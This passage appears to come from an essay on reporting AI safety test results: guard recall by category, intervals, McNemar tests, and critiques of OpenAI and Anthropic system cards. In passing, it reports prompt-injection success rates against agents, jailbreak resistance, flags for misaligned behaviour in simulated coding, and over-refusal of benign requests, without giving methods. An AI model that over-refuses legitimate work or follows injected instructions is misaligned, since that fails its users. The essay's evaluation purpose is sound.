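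> Version 2 is our most accurate guard yet. It scored 96.9% on a 2,000-item safety test, up from 95.5%. It catches 83% of violent threats, up from 67%, and 83% of its flags are correct.

Every number in that report is right. A better report of the same test follows.

#### Model report: should version 2 replace version 1?

The guard blocks messages in a consumer chat product. Before the test, the company decided to release a new version only if the lower end of the 95% interval for recall was above 70% in every harm category.

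The test has 1,800 safe messages and 200 unsafe ones. Of the safe messages, 1,200 are a random sample of ordinary traffic, and staff wrote the other 600 to resemble the four harms. All 200 unsafe messages come from user reports.

A program that always answers "safe" has an accuracy of 90.0% and a recall of zero. A keyword filter has an accuracy of 87.4%, a recall of 55.0% and a specificity of 91.0%.

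| Group | Items | Version 1 correct | Version 2 correct | Version 2 rate | 95% interval | Positive flips (fixed) | Negative flips (broken) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **All safe messages** | 1,800 | 1,737 | 1,764 | 98.0% | 97.2% to 98.6% | 40 | 13 |
| Ordinary traffic | 1,200 | 1,188 | 1,194 | 99.5% | 98.9% to 99.8% | 9 | 3 |
| Written to resemble harm | 600 | 549 | 570 | 95.0% | 93.0% to 96.5% | 31 | 10 |
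| **All unsafe messages** | 200 | 173 | 174 | 87.0% | 81.6% to 91.0% | 14 | 13 |
| Harassment | 120 | 108 | 114 | 95.0% | 89.5% to 97.7% | 9 | 3 |
| Fraud | 50 | 41 | 43 | 86.0% | 73.8% to 93.0% | 4 | 2 |
| Self-harm | 24 | 20 | 12 | 50.0% | 31.4% to 68.6% | 0 | 8 |
| Violent threats | 6 | 4 | 5 | 83.3% | 43.6% to 97.0% | 1 | 0 |

The headline number is the average recall across categories with at least 20 items, with each category weighted equally. The company fixed this rule in advance. The average fell from 85.1% to 77.0%.

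The fall in self-harm recall is statistically significant (exact McNemar test, p = 0.008), even at a threshold of 0.0125, which corrects for testing four categories. The drop in false alarms from 63 to 36 is also significant (p < 0.001). The test supports no claim about violent threats, because even if version 2 had caught all six, the confidence interval for recall would have started at 61%, below the required 70%.

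If 0.5% of real messages are unsafe and the mix of harms matches the test, version 2 would make about 435 correct flags, 65 misses and 500 false alarms per 100,000 messages. About 47% of its flags would be correct, but uncertainty alone in the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic makes anything from 29% to 66% plausible.

Two reviewers labelled every message without seeing the guard's answers. They disagreed on 60, and a third reviewer marked 30 of those as unsafe, so 30 of the 200 unsafe labels were disputed.

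The company will keep version 1 and collect more messages about self-harm and violent threats. It is releasing the label, category, source and both versions' answers for every item, but the text of only the 600 messages its staff wrote, because the rest are users' private messages.

#### How the short report misleads

Version 2 gave 28 more correct answers than version 1, and 27 of them were on safe messages. The short report presents this as a general gain in accuracy without mentioning that 1,800 of the 2,000 test messages were safe. The improvement it reports on violent threats comes from a single message. It also reports that 83% of flags were correct, but that figure applies only when a tenth of messages are unsafe, as in the test.

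The longer report also has a weakness. Users probably report blatant messages more often than subtle ones, so recall on unreported harm could be well below 87%. Readers who know where the unsafe messages came from can spot this and allow for it.

### Current practice at two developers

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra covers several of the ten points. Its main safety test uses the same kind of difficult conversations as the GPT-5.5 Instant tests, again without the product's extra safeguards. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It also advises against comparing them with most scores in older cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

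The card plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. OpenAI describes Astra as a Pareto improvement over the earlier GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 models, meaning it gained on one measure without losing on the other. A chart like this is much more informative than a refusal score alone.

The card's results for biology are less favourable to Astra.

| Biology requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
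|---|---:|---:|
| Severe: safe responses | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use: safe responses | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Benign: not needlessly refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |

In OpenAI's own tests, refusals of benign biology requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI prints no item counts or intervals with these scores, so readers can't tell whether the rise is more than chance. SecureBio, an outside group that tested the model together with its safeguards, found a larger increase. Astra refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%. Youden's J rose from 0.65 to 0.78, so the safeguarded model separates the two kinds of request better, but a biologist who saw only the overall chart would not expect more refusals of benign requests.

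The card does give 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra resisted 91.5% of the prompts about hacking (88.4% to 94.4%) and 98.3% of those about severe violence (96.9% to 99.5%). Even without a count, a reader can estimate from the widths of these intervals that each category had roughly 350 to 400 prompts.

Every prompt in the jailbreak test is an attack, so a model can score high by refusing too much. OpenAI acknowledges that the higher scores of GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, may partly reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests.

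The most useful counts in the card come from a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI. On 50,319 matched tasks, GPT-6 Sol had 42 flags for seriously misaligned behaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol had 66. The card doesn't give the number of tasks on which both models were flagged, but readers can still test the difference. If each of a model's flags came from a different task, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.03 with no overlap between the models, and a smaller one with any overlap. Without the counts, readers would have only the card's "36% fewer", which could also describe a fall from 11 flags to seven.

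Anthropic (2026) is more open about test sizes on its Transparency Hub, which summarises its system cards in plain language. Its election test for Claude Haiku 5.5 has 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests. The model responded safely to all the harmful requests and refused one of the legitimate ones (0.33%). Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused none, and Anthropic correctly describes the difference as within the margin of error. Because the summary gives the counts, readers can work out that up to about 1% of similar harmful requests could still get an unsafe response.

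A test of malicious coding has 61 harmful requests and 61 permitted ones, and Anthropic ran each ten times. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the harmful requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones. If the ten runs of a request were independent, the margin of error on the refusal rate would be about 2.9 points. If the model always treated the same request the same way, the margin would be about 9.1 points. The true margin lies between the two, so the 0.9-point gap between Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which refused 85.2%, is very little evidence that Sonnet refuses more often.

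The weights behind an overall rate are harder to find. Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 against attackers who hide instructions in web pages and other material that an agent reads, and it reports an overall success rate of 7.1% for attackers with up to 15 attempts. The rate was 0.2% in coding, 4.0% in tool use and 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen. If those are the only three settings, an equal-weight average would be 9.5%, so the overall figure must give computer use less than a third of the weight. A company that wants an agent to operate computers should use the 24.4% rather than the 7.1%.

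The next table records what the developers give in the text and tables of these two documents, leaving charts aside.

| Test | Items in each group | 95% intervals | Weights | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: jailbreak prompts | No | Yes | No total | No |
| OpenAI: biology requests | No | No | No total | Yes |
| OpenAI: simulated coding work | Yes | No | One group | Not applicable |
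| Anthropic: election requests | Yes | Only a remark on the margin of error | No total | Yes |
| Anthropic: malicious coding | Yes | No | No total | Yes |
| Anthropic: hidden instructions | No | No | No | No |

No test in the table has both item counts and intervals. Counts are more useful, because a reader can calculate a simple interval from a count and a score. The tests also lack the number of items that changed in each direction between versions, which would add only two columns to a table. The GPT-5.5 Instant results discussed earlier lacked these numbers too.

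### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on reporting is recent and mostly voluntary. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and "analyzing and reporting results". According to the announcement, consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible tests are "only beginning to emerge". NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff but also invited comments from people who use evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists.

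NIST's companion document on statistics, AI 800-3, says that common ways of analysing and reporting benchmarks may "rely on implicit assumptions", "conflate different notions of system performance" or "fail to accurately quantify uncertainty". A report can avoid these faults by stating its assumptions, specifying whether a score describes the test questions or similar questions in general, and giving an interval that suits that choice.

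NIST demonstrated its preferred statistical models on 22 language models and three popular benchmarks. The statistical models also estimate each item's difficulty, which could help readers of a safety report judge whether a category's low score comes from unusually hard items. A category of six items would still be too small for this.

An international network of government AI institutes published its own best-practice document in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026), but the document excludes much of what a safety report needs, including refusal testing and the interpretation of results. It would therefore give little direct help to a developer reporting the most common kind of safety score, the share of harmful requests that a model refused. For tests of AI agents, it refers readers to other documents, including NIST's draft.

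The industry benchmark AILuminate comes closer to a fixed format, since it gives every model an overall grade and one for each hazard. But each grade covers a wide range, so one model graded "Good" can give violating responses three times as often as another. The grades are useful for quickly spotting hazards that a model handles poorly, but comparing two models requires the violation rates and counts behind the grades.

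*EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for a standard reporting format, argues that reporting standards have not kept pace with the importance of evaluation. It compares the situation to chemistry, which lacked common standards until the Karlsruhe Congress of 1860. The comparison is somewhat exaggerated, but the practical problem is similar. When one developer reports intervals without counts and another does the opposite, readers have to work out the missing figures before they can compare the results.

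### Objections to detailed reports

System cards are already very long. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, with separate results for harmful requests, benign requests and longer conversations. Most people won't read long tables, and adding counts and intervals to every table would make the card less inviting.

A short summary before the tables helps if it includes the bad results. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* has a numbered list of findings and a link to the full card. Its entry on higher-risk scenarios reports the Pareto improvement but omits the biology results that go in the opposite direction.

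A summary can show a hurried reader where to look by naming the weak categories in two or three sentences. Anthropic has published summaries that do this. In June 2026, it described Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as similar overall to its previous models, then reported regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, it described performance as "broadly comparable" to that of Opus 5 but added that the new model did slightly worse on single harmful requests, mainly those about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the new model improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations.

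A summary needs numbers as well as words, because words alone can understate a change. On requests that could reinforce disordered eating, Anthropic describes Opus 5.5's harmless response rate as slightly below that of Opus 5, at 95.64% against 96.89%. But the share of responses that weren't harmless rose from 3.11% to 4.36%, a relative increase of 40%.

The tables are also worth printing, even though few people read them, because one reader who finds a problem can warn many others. In the benchmark of 14 guard models, an outsider could discover the top-ranked guard's weakness on StrongREJECT only because the paper reported results for each source.

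A more serious objection is that detailed results help people who want to misuse a model. If a company reports that its guard misses half of all self-harm messages, or a certain kind of weapons question, it tells abusers where to try. For this reason, OpenAI withholds some details of its safeguards from the public version of its report.

This is a good reason to withhold the successful prompts, the attack methods and the exact cutoffs, but a much weaker reason to withhold a category's score. Someone who wants to abuse a public model can try it in several categories within minutes, while a school or hospital choosing a guard would need hundreds of labelled messages to measure the same weakness. Publishing scores seems possible even for dangerous subjects, since OpenAI published Astra's jailbreak results for biology, violence and hacking separately. A short delay is reasonable for a severe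 weakness that the company has just found and can fix soon, as it is for a newly discovered software flaw. An indefinite delay would leave customers relying on protection they don't have.

Developers may also train on test items, deliberately or by accident, and later scores then overstate how well a model handles new requests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that avoids this by testing models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. But outsiders can't check hidden items for wrong labels, near-duplicates or safe messages that all come from one source, and the earlier examples show how much such faults can change a score.

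A tester who doesn't publish every message can still publish a file with each item's label, category, source and group of related items, along with both versions' answers. This file contains no harmful text, and readers could use it to repeat the McNemar test, change the weights or recalculate the intervals. The tester could also publish a small sample of the messages to show what the labels mean, and let an independent evaluator inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement.
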